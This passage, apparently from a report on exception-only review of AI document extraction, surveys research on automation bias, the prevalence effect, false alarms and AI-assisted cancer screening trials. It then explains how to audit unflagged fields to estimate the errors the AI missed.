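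Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message helped because people inferred that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. This is a guess, because they did not record how long people took. Participants also saw all four kinds of message in one session, so they may have assumed that images without a deferral message were easy for the AI and tried less hard on them. That could explain part of the 3.5-point gain.

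Every item in a review queue carries a flag, so a message that stands out when it appears on half the images may lose its effect on a clerk who sees it 300 times a day. The researchers doubt that their results will hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the deferral message, though combining the messages affected them somewhat differently.

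### Clinicians and hidden predictions

Unlike the wildlife study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) includes a condition in which people worked without any AI in the background. The researchers asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment.

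Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For each of those six, an AI scored each disease from 0 to 100. One group of clinicians saw every score. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them, but still saw the patient's other scores. The main results cover only the diseases whose scores the system would hide.

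| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Misleading scores reduced clinicians' accuracy by 12 points compared with working without AI. When the scores were hidden, the loss was 7 points and not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition with unaided work and report no direct test of the 5-point difference between the two. Clinicians working with the scores hidden gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they missed significantly more needed ones.

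Being told that the model had deferred did not return clinicians to the way they worked alone. They may have taken the deferral as a hint that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had to confirm that it did not mean this before they could continue the survey. The researchers also suggest that the visible scores made the other diseases come to mind more easily. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, but any extra effort this prompted did not prevent the missed treatments.

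Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Familiarity with such tools might help, but the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

The filter was unusually good because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. This let them study how people respond to a deferral without the effects of a poor filter, but no working system has the right answers in advance. If the extraction system in the running example hid every flagged value, 63% of the hidden values would be correct, and clerks would lose whatever help those had given. The 5-point recovery is therefore probably too optimistic for a real system.

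The closest parallel in extraction is a form with most fields already filled in and a note asking the clerk to complete the one left blank. Suppose the blank field is for an early-payment discount, which many invoices don't offer. A clerk who takes the blank to mean there is no discount will leave it empty, just as the clinicians left patients untreated. This is less likely with a required field such as the total, because the clerk knows there must be a value on the page.

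The two studies measured different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Bondi and colleagues compared images with and without a message in a session where AI was always present. They reported overall accuracy but did not separate missed animals from false sightings, so their results would not show a shift from one kind of error to the other. For the same reason, an organisation that tests a deferral message should count missed errors and spoiled values separately.

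### When errors are rare and when they are common

Reviewers can also infer from a flag how likely an error is. In the running example, 37% of flagged fields are wrong, compared with 4% of all fields. With a much more accurate model and a cautious threshold, only 2% of the fields in the queue could be wrong. Research on visual search suggests that a clerk would judge the same field differently in these two queues.

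The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare and raise more false alarms when they are common. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in an experiment where people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Psychologists explain this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before saying "yes". In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, people demanded far more evidence when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably.

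The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis. The shift was larger when prevalence differed more between the conditions, and it did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

A simple version of the theory shows what this could mean for a review queue. Suppose each field gives the clerk an impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of correct fields vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and impressions of wrong fields vary around d′ with the same spread. The higher d′ is, the easier the two are to tell apart. The clerk rejects a value when the impression exceeds a cut-off k. If a share p of the fields are wrong, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes in total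 is

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The running example assumes that a clerk corrects 90% of wrong fields and spoils 1% of correct ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6. A clerk with that d′ who used the best cut-off for each queue would perform as follows.

| | 37% of fields wrong | 2% of fields wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields that the clerk rejects | 95% | 77% |
| Correct fields that the clerk rejects | 2.6% | 0.2% |

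The clerk with the cleaner queue is no less able or careful, but misses nearly five times as large a share of the errors. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this is the right way to work. But a missed error often does more harm. If it does ten times as much harm as a wrongly rejected value, the best cut-off for the 2% queue is lower, and the clerk should catch 91% of the errors and reject 1.2% of the correct values. An organisation that wants this has to tell its clerks how harmful a missed error is, because they learn from the queue only that nearly every value is correct.

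Smaller changes in the share of wrong fields in the queue affect the catch rate much less. Raising the threshold in the running example reduced that share from 37% to 23%, which in this model lowers the clerk's catch rate only from 95% to 93%. Holding the catch rate fixed in the earlier calculation therefore caused only a small error.

### Checking identities and other comparisons

In most prevalence experiments, people search a picture for something. A clerk more often compares a stored value with a printed one, which resembles checking a face against a photo ID. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem, since Weatherford, Roberson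 and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs.

Other evidence from face matching is less consistent. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that two studies found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare, though several found that people became more inclined to call a pair a match. It also reports that nobody knew whether the frequency of mismatches changes how often people follow an AI's advice. This matters for extraction because the clerk judges a value that the AI has proposed.

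Rarity can also make people apply a category more broadly when they sort ambiguous items and nobody tells them whether they were right. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reading X-rays were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, as the prevalence effect predicts, but novices were more willing when fractures were rare. By analogy, a new clerk whose queue contains few errors might start to reject correct values because they are formatted oddly.

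Much of this effect appears to depend on feedback. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift towards "no target" was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Each confirmed "no" reminds them how rare the targets are. Clerks usually get no such feedback, so the laboratory figures probably overstate the effect in document review. The invoice total may be an exception, because the clerk can see whether the sum check passes after changing a number.

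The evidence that common targets increase false alarms is also weaker than the evidence that rare targets get missed. In four experiments on continuous search, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reported more misses when targets were rare but no increase in false alarms when they were common. Reviewers whose queue contains many real errors may therefore wrongly reject fewer correct values than the simple model predicts.

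### Breast X-rays with and without AI

AI already sorts some breast-screening images by risk, which creates lists with an unusually high share of cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how such a list affects radiologists, using 758 mammograms from routine screening in Sweden, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists who did not know this proportion assessed the images, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The study compared their decisions with those other radiologists had made about the same images during routine screening, where cancers are rare.

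| | Original screening | Study without AI | Study with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98% | 67% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that many of the women had cancer and unconsciously became more willing to recall them. The change is large, and its direction fits the prevalence effect. The equivalent in a queue of extracted fields would be clerks catching more errors but also changing many correct values.

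However, prevalence can't explain the whole difference. If the radiologists had only changed how much evidence they demanded, d′ would have stayed about the same, but the published rates imply that it fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. The study radiologists were therefore also worse at telling the two groups of women apart. One likely reason is that they couldn't see earlier images or patient histories, which the original radiologists could at least partly consult. The study radiologists were also different people from the original ones, and no real patient depended on their answers.

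The comparison with AI is better controlled because the same radiologists read the same images both times. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so it flagged relatively few images as suspicious, and the radiologists' own thresholds moved closer to it. They cleared many more healthy women and found 16 cancers they had missed the first time, but they missed 39 they had previously found. Nearly all the judgements they changed went from suspicious to healthy. Their ability, measured by d′, improved to about 1.8, although the AI session always came second and the earlier reading may have helped.

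An AI's own standard can therefore offset the effect of a list rich in errors. In extraction, seeing a proposed value makes reviewers more likely to accept it, as the previous section described, while a queue full of real errors makes them more likely to reject it. Which effect is stronger for clerks is unknown. The researchers expect radiologists to miss more cancers on a list where cancers are rare, but this is a prediction from other work because the study included no such list.

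### Frequent false flags

When every item in a queue has been flagged, each correct item is a false alarm. If 2% of the fields in the queue are wrong, 98% of the flags are false alarms. Errors are then rare, and clerks also have good reason to stop taking flags seriously.

False flags reduce compliance, in the sense introduced earlier. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to setting alarm thresholds low so that nothing dangerous gets through. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and people lose trust, react more slowly and respond less often.

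The cry-wolf effect would appear as quick approval of flagged invoices. A clerk can't ignore a flag the way a driver can ignore a warning sound, because the invoice stays in the queue until somebody deals with it. But the clerk can open the invoice and just accept the proposed value, and the records would still show a completed review.

Not every experiment has found this effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 adults look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. A detection aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine in one set of trials and on 24% in another. The researchers had the aid miss fewer mines in the second set, so it was right 83% of the time in both.

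People who did not know the false alarm rate became slightly more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Those who knew the rate kept a steadier standard for reporting a mine and trusted the aid more. With the aid that raised more false alarms, participants were slightly worse at telling mines from other objects than they had been without any aid. They were right 82% of the time with this aid and 84% without one.

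Even at the higher false alarm rate, 79% of the alarms in this experiment were correct, so Knocton and colleagues did not test anything like a queue in which 37% or 2% of the items are real errors. They note that, in earlier research, people complied less with an aid as the share of correct alarms fell. Studies of collision warnings for drivers have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance barely changed. One found a benefit, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

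In the test closest to document review, *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021), 47 people corrected passages using a simulated spelling checker with two settings. On an easy passage with 13 misspellings, the sensitive setting marked all 13, plus nine correct words. The stricter setting marked only seven of the misspellings and three correct words.

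The sensitive setting tripled the false marks but did no visible harm on average. People left 6.8 errors in easy passages with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the stricter one, and the two settings were also close on difficult passages. On easy passages, however, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker ones did better with the stricter setting. Part of this difference could be chance, because the interaction between setting and ability was significant for only one of the study's two measures of ability.

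Participants preferred the setting that suited them no more often than the one that didn't, so asking clerks which threshold they like may be a poor way to choose one. Each passage took less than ten minutes, so the experiment can't show what effect months of false flags would have.

Alberdi and colleagues argued that false marks may also draw attention away from the rest of a highlight screen. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study by Zheng and colleagues in which more false marks led people to miss more possible cancers in unmarked areas.

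### Misread digits and ambiguous fields

None of these experiments used flagged fields from an extraction system, but going by the simple model, the prevalence effect would be strongest where wrong and correct fields are hard to tell apart. With a d′ of 2 instead of 3.6, a clerk trying to make the fewest total mistakes would catch 77% of the errors in a queue where 37% of the fields are wrong, but only 17% in a queue where 2% are wrong.

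Expectation can have little influence on a clerk's answer when the proposed total is 1,724 and the printed total is 1,224, provided that the clerk looks at both numbers. It can have much more when the clerk must choose between "invoice amount" and "amount payable". Participants in the emissions experiment missed most errors of this second kind even though wrong values were common there, so clerks would probably miss an even larger share if such errors were rare.

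Some of the other findings should carry over better than others. Flagged fields should be harder than average in any system whose flags work, so the warning about average accuracy applies directly. It is doubtful that the improvement from announcing a deferral would carry over, because it came from a session in which only some images had the message. Clerks could plausibly tend to leave blank fields empty when the information is optional, but this is untested. The evidence on false flags is too mixed to establish at what point clerks start approving values without checking them.

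Clerks also base their expectations on items they have recently seen, so those expectations may be out of date. *How one block of trials influences the next* studied how the frequency of disease in one set of skin images affects decisions about later images. A clerk who spends the morning on a new supplier's invoices, where half the flags are real errors, may be just as suspicious of a familiar supplier's invoices in the afternoon and change correct values. The reverse order is more dangerous, because a clerk used to false flags may approve the new supplier's errors before noticing the change.

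## Trials and working systems in which people see a machine's selection

Most of the experiments described so far were short, and no real decision depended on the answers. In larger tests in cancer screening, laboratories and clinics have let machines choose what staff look at in samples and images from hundreds of thousands of women, and compared the results with those of ordinary reading.

### Chosen fields on a cervical slide

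In cervical screening, a technician called a cytoscreener traditionally searches a whole slide of cells through a microscope. An imaging system can instead scan the slide first and pick the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. One product shows the cytoscreener 22 fields and another shows 10. The cytoscreener examines the whole slide if any field looks abnormal, and otherwise ends the first reading.

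*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested both products in a randomised trial of 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. A single laboratory read one third of the slides manually and the other two thirds both manually and with an imager. Staff reading a slide manually did not know whether it would also be read with an imager. In both processes, staff usually rechecked slides that seemed normal with a rapid review of the whole slide, which takes about 90 seconds.

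The main outcome was detection of cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat. The table covers the slides that had both readings.

| | Manual reading | Assisted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Serious abnormalities detected, out of 707 | 660 | 608 |
| False alarms among 45,782 other women | 1,478 | 1,218 |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Average time for the first reading | 5.3–5.4 minutes | 1.3–1.6 minutes |

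Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The trial could measure only relative sensitivity because doctors rarely examined women whom both readings had cleared. Assisted reading missed 83 abnormalities that manual reading found, but it found 31 that manual reading missed.

Reviewers were able to re-examine 61 of the 83 missed cases. In 46 of them, the imager had shown the abnormal cells and the cytoscreener had not recognised them. In the other 15, the imager had not selected the abnormal cells. The running example has the opposite pattern, with 1,200 errors that the system never flags and only 280 that reviewers see and miss. Hindsight may have made the cells easier to recognise on re-examination, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a good selection guarantees a good decision.

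The reviewers also examined 39 of the misread slides to find out why they were misread. In seven, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field, where a cytoscreener could overlook them. Manual readers move across the slide in overlapping fields, so a cell at the edge of one view is closer to the middle of the next. The reviewers thought that seeing only selected fields also deprived people of the context that helps them interpret an ambiguous group of cells. Bruno has a similar problem when he sees a small image of the invoice total without the rest of the page.

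None of this proves that the cytoscreeners trusted the machine too much. They may have assumed that the imager would make any abnormality obvious, or read too quickly. The trial protocol also kept them from seeing where the two readings disagreed. One cytoscreener asked for training that would show staff whether they were making mistakes.

With assistance, staff read 60% to 80% more slides a day, according to Kitchener and colleagues. This was a smaller gain than the reading times alone would imply, because staff still had to do rapid reviews and other work. A laboratory with 80,000 slides a year would need six full-time cytoscreeners instead of eight or nine. But the equipment cost about as much as it saved, and the cost per serious abnormality detected was almost the same (£2,892 with assistance and £2,838 without). The cytoscreeners generally found assisted reading more monotonous. Kitchener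 and colleagues recommended against introducing it.

Newer software may do better. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) summarises a randomised crossover trial in several centres. Assisted reading was more sensitive than manual reading and much faster, with similar specificity. Showing people a selection therefore does not always cause a loss like the one in Manchester.

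### Slides that nobody would need to read

One of the two imagers in the Manchester trial also ranks whole slides. It marks up to a quarter of them "No Further Review", so the laboratory could file them as normal without anyone looking at them. This is very close to exception-only review. In the trial, people read these slides anyway, so Kitchener and colleagues could count the abnormal slides that would have gone unread.

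The imager gave this mark to 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%). These slides contained 10 of the 321 serious abnormalities (3.1%). Among women attending for routine screening, they contained 2 of 222. Kitchener and colleagues judged the feature reliable enough to consider further, although they rejected assisted reading.

The imager sorted the remaining slides into five groups, from most to least suspicious. The published counts show what would have happened if the laboratory had stopped reading at different points in the ranking.

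| Groups that people read | Share of all slides | Share of serious abnormalities on those slides |
|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious group only | 15% | 64% |
| Top two | 30% | 77% |
| Top three | 46% | 86% |
| Top four | 61% | 91% |
| All five | 78% | 97% |

The imager's results illustrate the choice an organisation makes when it sets a threshold. The most suspicious group contains one serious abnormality for every 15 slides, the fifth group one for every 193, and the "No Further Review" group one for every 457. The imager achieves a flag recall of 97% largely because it leaves nearly four fifths of the slides in the review queue.

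At the same rates, the extraction system in the running example would fail to flag only about 125 of its 4,000 errors, but clerks would have to check nearly 79,000 of the 100,000 fields. A supplier that advertises 97% flag recall should therefore also say how many items people would have to check.

The rapid review added little protection for patients whose slides were marked "No Further Review". Staff questioned 26 of these slides, and the worst abnormality among them was mild and did not need treatment. The review missed all four of the most serious cases. By analogy, asking clerks to glance over unflagged fields may reassure people without finding many errors, although a wrong date is easier to spot than a few abnormal cells.

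A high rate of agreement with the machine is weaker evidence than a count of missed cases. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* reported that, among 0.7 million women screened, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal classifications. In Manchester, however, readers called about 95% of all slides normal or inadequate, so even a random selection would have produced high agreement. The remaining women, fewer than 1%, matter most, and how much they matter depends on how many had a serious abnormality.

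### Mammograms tagged as normal

Breast screening provides a more recent test of what happens when people can still see the cases a machine labels safe. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist, but radiologists still had the complete images and could disagree with the tag.

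In PRAIM, the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software or their usual software. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through the AI software. The computer also calculated tags for the control group but did not show them to the readers. PRAIM therefore has both the comparison group and the separate count needed to test for over-trust.

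Radiologists using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag and no alert. They may have relaxed when they saw the tag, but normal images probably take less time to read anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the effect of the tag is unknown.

What radiologists found is more informative. This table, calculated from the published counts, includes only the examinations that the AI tagged as normal.

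| | AI group (154,891 women) | Control group (107,164 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 women | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 women | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The AI group found 20 cancers among these examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. This shortfall is consistent with over-trust, and it is in the same direction as the results of laboratory studies of cancers that software leaves unmarked.

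But there are good reasons to doubt that over-trust explains the whole gap. The numbers are small (20 cancers against 25), and the difference is at the edge of what chance could produce. If radiologists had relied on the tag, they should also have sent fewer women to a consensus conference. But they sent about the same share and recalled slightly more, and the shortfall appears only at the biopsy stage.

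How radiologists used the software could also have created a gap. Some preferred to read normal-tagged examinations in the AI software and the rest in their usual software, partly because the usual software had better tools for suspicious images. If a radiologist noticed something suspicious in a normal-tagged examination and switched before reporting it, the cancer could have been counted in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected their main results for the radiologists' choices, but these counts are uncorrected.

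The correction also affects the main results. After it, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, a rate 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Before the correction, the AI group had a clearly higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4) and a smaller advantage in detection (6.4 against 6.0). The researchers tested the correction in several ways and got similar results each time. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, and some of the authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

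Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, the number of readings would have fallen by 57%. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower.

The loss looks small because it includes only the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. If the tag made them less watchful, they missed other cancers that they would otherwise have found. The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. PRAIM has not yet reported how many women in each group developed a cancer between screening rounds.

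### An alert after the radiologist has decided

PRAIM's software had a second feature, the safety net. A radiologist first read the mammogram without marks on the image. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert with the location and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The AI rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. The alert appeared in only 2,233 of them, those in which the radiologist had not already reported something suspicious. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, and these cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group.

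The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts and spent a median of 99 seconds on each examination with an alert. The study can't yet show how many of the rejected alerts were right, because that depends on which of those women later develop cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This claim may be slightly too strong, since every woman had two readers and the second might have caught some of them. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were not yet invasive, and some might never have caused harm. Still, the benefit is much larger than the possible loss of about 16 cancers among the normal-tagged examinations.

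The safety net improves the catch rate but leaves flag recall unchanged. It can catch a cancer that the AI detects and a person misses, but it gives no alert when the AI classifies the image as normal. An extraction system with the same feature might warn a clerk who approves a flagged total that still fails the sum check, but it would not warn about a wrong bank account number that the system scored with high confidence.

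### One radiologist, or none

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammography examination a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations with low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those with high risk went to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

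The trial randomised more than 100,000 women. Its earlier reports found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results and counts interval cancers, because screening can detect more cancers without missing fewer. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

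| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These figures come from Epocrates' *AI assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but it did not show that the AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity improved significantly, though part of the improvement could come from finding cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years, because every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity.

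The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can reduce radiologists' reading without missing many more cancers. It is weaker evidence for showing reviewers only flagged items, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas, which may have made up for having only one reader.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes another trial, in which researchers put the examinations of 31,301 women through two processes in parallel. In the first, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the second, software labelled the 19,917 low-risk examinations (64% of the total) as normal with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

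The AI process detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the standard process. The AI process also recalled about 15% more women, so it did not meet the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard reading on recalls. About 2% of the cases on the radiologists' list were cancers, instead of the usual 0.6%. The prevalence effect may therefore have made the radiologists more willing to recall women, although the AI's marks could also have done so.

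The higher total means that the extra cancers found with AI support outnumbered any that the machine wrongly cleared. The unread examinations could still have contained cancers. Similarly, an organisation could catch more errors in total by giving clerks better tools for flagged fields, even while its system continued to pass wrong account numbers.

### What differs in document extraction

In both screening and extraction, people look for a few problems among many normal items, but the two tasks differ in ways that affect how far results from one apply to the other.

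| | Cervical slides | Mammograms | Exception-only extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the problems are | 1.5% of women in MAVARIC | 0.6% of women in PRAIM | 4% of fields in the running example |
| Who sees what the machine did not select | Staff, in a rapid review | One or two radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM | Nobody |
| How a missed problem comes to light | At a later test or when cancer develops | Often as an interval cancer | When somebody checks the document or notices the consequences |

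When a problem is rare, few of the unselected cases will have it, even if the machine misses some. In Manchester, a machine missed 3% of serious abnormalities, but only about one in 457 of the slides left unread had one. If wrong fields are more common than serious abnormalities, a system that flags the same share of them will leave more errors among the unflagged fields.

The screening systems also flagged far more cases than most organisations would want to check. In PRAIM's control group, only 2% of the detected cancers had a normal tag, but 47% of all examinations lacked one. At the same rates, the running example would have about 80 unflagged errors, and clerks would have to check about 48,000 fields, more than six times the original queue. Extraction software may separate correct values from errors more easily than this, but an organisation can't assume so from the screening results.

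The greatest difference from flagged-only review is that people in these studies read the cases the machine classified as safe, at least while the researchers were measuring its performance. An organisation that hides unflagged fields from the first day has no count of what the machine missed.

Missed cancers also tend to be discovered later, unlike wrong data. A woman with an interval cancer eventually sees a doctor, and a screening programme can link the diagnosis to her earlier mammogram. But researchers had to wait two years to learn which cancers had been missed in the MASAI trial, while a clerk can usually find the right date on an invoice within a minute.

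## Estimating the errors among unflagged items

To learn what its extraction system missed, an organisation needs somebody to check documents in which the system flagged nothing. Otherwise the main evidence is the log of reviewers' corrections, which covers only flagged fields.

### What the log of corrections leaves out

In the running example, clerks check 7,600 flagged fields and change 2,568 of them, about a third. The log of these checks would be the same whether the other 92,400 fields contained 100 errors or 10,000, but flag recall would be 97% in the first case and 22% in the second. With the 1,200 unflagged errors assumed in the example, recall is 70%.

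Medical statisticians call this problem partial verification. It arises, for instance, when only patients with a positive screening test have a biopsy. The biopsies show how often a positive result is right, but nobody learns how many patients with a negative result have the disease.

The log can be misleading even about the flagged fields, because approving a wrong value leaves the same entry as approving a correct one. If clerks caught half the flagged errors instead of 90%, the share of flags leading to a change would fall from 34% to 19%. A manager might conclude that the model had improved or that the system flags too many fields.

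The obvious response is to lower the threshold so the system flags fewer fields. The first two columns below use the settings compared earlier, and the third uses a more lenient one.

| | r = 85%, f = 12% | r = 70%, f = 5% | r = 50%, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in the queue | 14,920 | 7,600 | 3,920 |
| Flagged fields that clerks change | 21% | 34% | 46% |
| Errors that clerks correct | 3,060 | 2,520 | 1,800 |
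| Errors never flagged | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the queue gets shorter and the log records fewer corrections. A manager who takes this to mean that extraction has improved may lower the threshold again, which reduces the recorded corrections further. The model hasn't changed, but the number of unflagged errors has more than tripled. The arithmetic shows only that the log makes this mistake easy to make, and how often managers make it is unknown.

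Retraining could strengthen the loop. A study by the law firm Redgrave, quoted in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, describes how software that helps lawyers find relevant documents can learn from reviewers' mistakes. When a reviewer marks a relevant document as irrelevant, the software's next round of training uses that label as if it were correct. An extraction model trained on clerks' approvals could learn the errors they missed in the same way.

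### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample supplies the missing count. The procedure has six steps:

1. List every unflagged field from a set period, such as a month, including fields that the model left empty.
2. Have software pick fields from the list at random, so that each has the same chance of selection. Taking the first few hundred could miss a supplier whose invoices arrive late in the month.
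3. Have a person read each selected value from the source document without seeing the AI's value, and then compare the two.
4. Divide the number of wrong fields by the sample size to estimate the error rate.
5. Multiply that rate by the number of unflagged fields to estimate the number of unflagged errors.
6. Calculate flag recall:

flag recall = flagged errors / (flagged errors + estimated unflagged errors)

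Suppose the organisation samples 300 of its 92,400 unflagged fields and finds four errors. The estimated error rate is 1.3%, or about 1,230 errors across all unflagged fields. With 2,800 flagged errors, the estimated flag recall is 69%, close to the true 70%.

The log doesn't give the figure of 2,800. It records 2,568 changes, 48 of which replaced a correct value with a wrong one, and it omits the 280 flagged errors that clerks approved. The organisation should therefore also recheck a random sample of flagged fields after review, which measures the catch rate too.

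The errors in the sample can also reveal a common cause. In the version of the example where the model misreads one supplier's invoices, that supplier accounts for 900 of the 1,200 unflagged errors, so about three of the four errors in the sample would come from it. That would be a good reason to check the rest of its invoices.

To find invoice lines that the model skipped, the organisation also has to pick some whole documents at random and have someone check them for information missing from the database.

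### How many fields to check

Four errors in 300 items give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.4%, which means roughly 340 to 3,100 unflagged errors. Flag recall could be anywhere from 47% to 89%.

Unflagged fields can contain errors even when a random sample of them has none. If 300 randomly chosen fields are all correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size), so the unflagged fields could still contain more than 900 errors. In the running example, about 1 in 50 samples of 300 fields would contain no errors by chance.

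For an estimate within a margin *m* of the true rate *p*, with 95% confidence, the approximate sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With an error rate of 1.3% and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives about 1,970 fields. Checking them at a minute each would take 33 hours, compared with 1,540 hours for all the unflagged fields. This would place flag recall between about 63% and 79%. Halving the margin would require four times as many checks.

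The sample size needed depends on the decision. Under the cost rule from earlier, checking unflagged phone numbers is worthwhile only if more than 5.6% are wrong. If the 300 sampled fields were all phone numbers and four were wrong, the upper end of the interval would be 3.4%, low enough to conclude that checking the rest isn't worthwhile. For bank account numbers, the break-even rate was 0.07%. To show that the true rate is lower, the organisation would need to check about 4,300 randomly chosen unflagged account numbers and find no errors.

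### Sampling costly fields more heavily

If 5,000 of the unflagged fields were account numbers, a simple random sample of 1,970 would include only about 107 of them. The organisation could instead check 1,000 account numbers and 970 other fields, then weight each result by the number of unflagged fields it represents.

| | Account numbers | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged fields | 5,000 | 87,400 |
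| Fields checked | 1,000 | 970 |
| Errors found | 4 | 13 |
| Fields that each checked field represents | 5 | about 90 |
| Estimated errors | 20 | 1,171 |

The total is 1,191 errors, or 1.3% of all unflagged fields. Without the weights, 17 errors in 1,970 checks would give a lower rate, 0.9%, because account numbers make up a far larger share of the sample than of the database.

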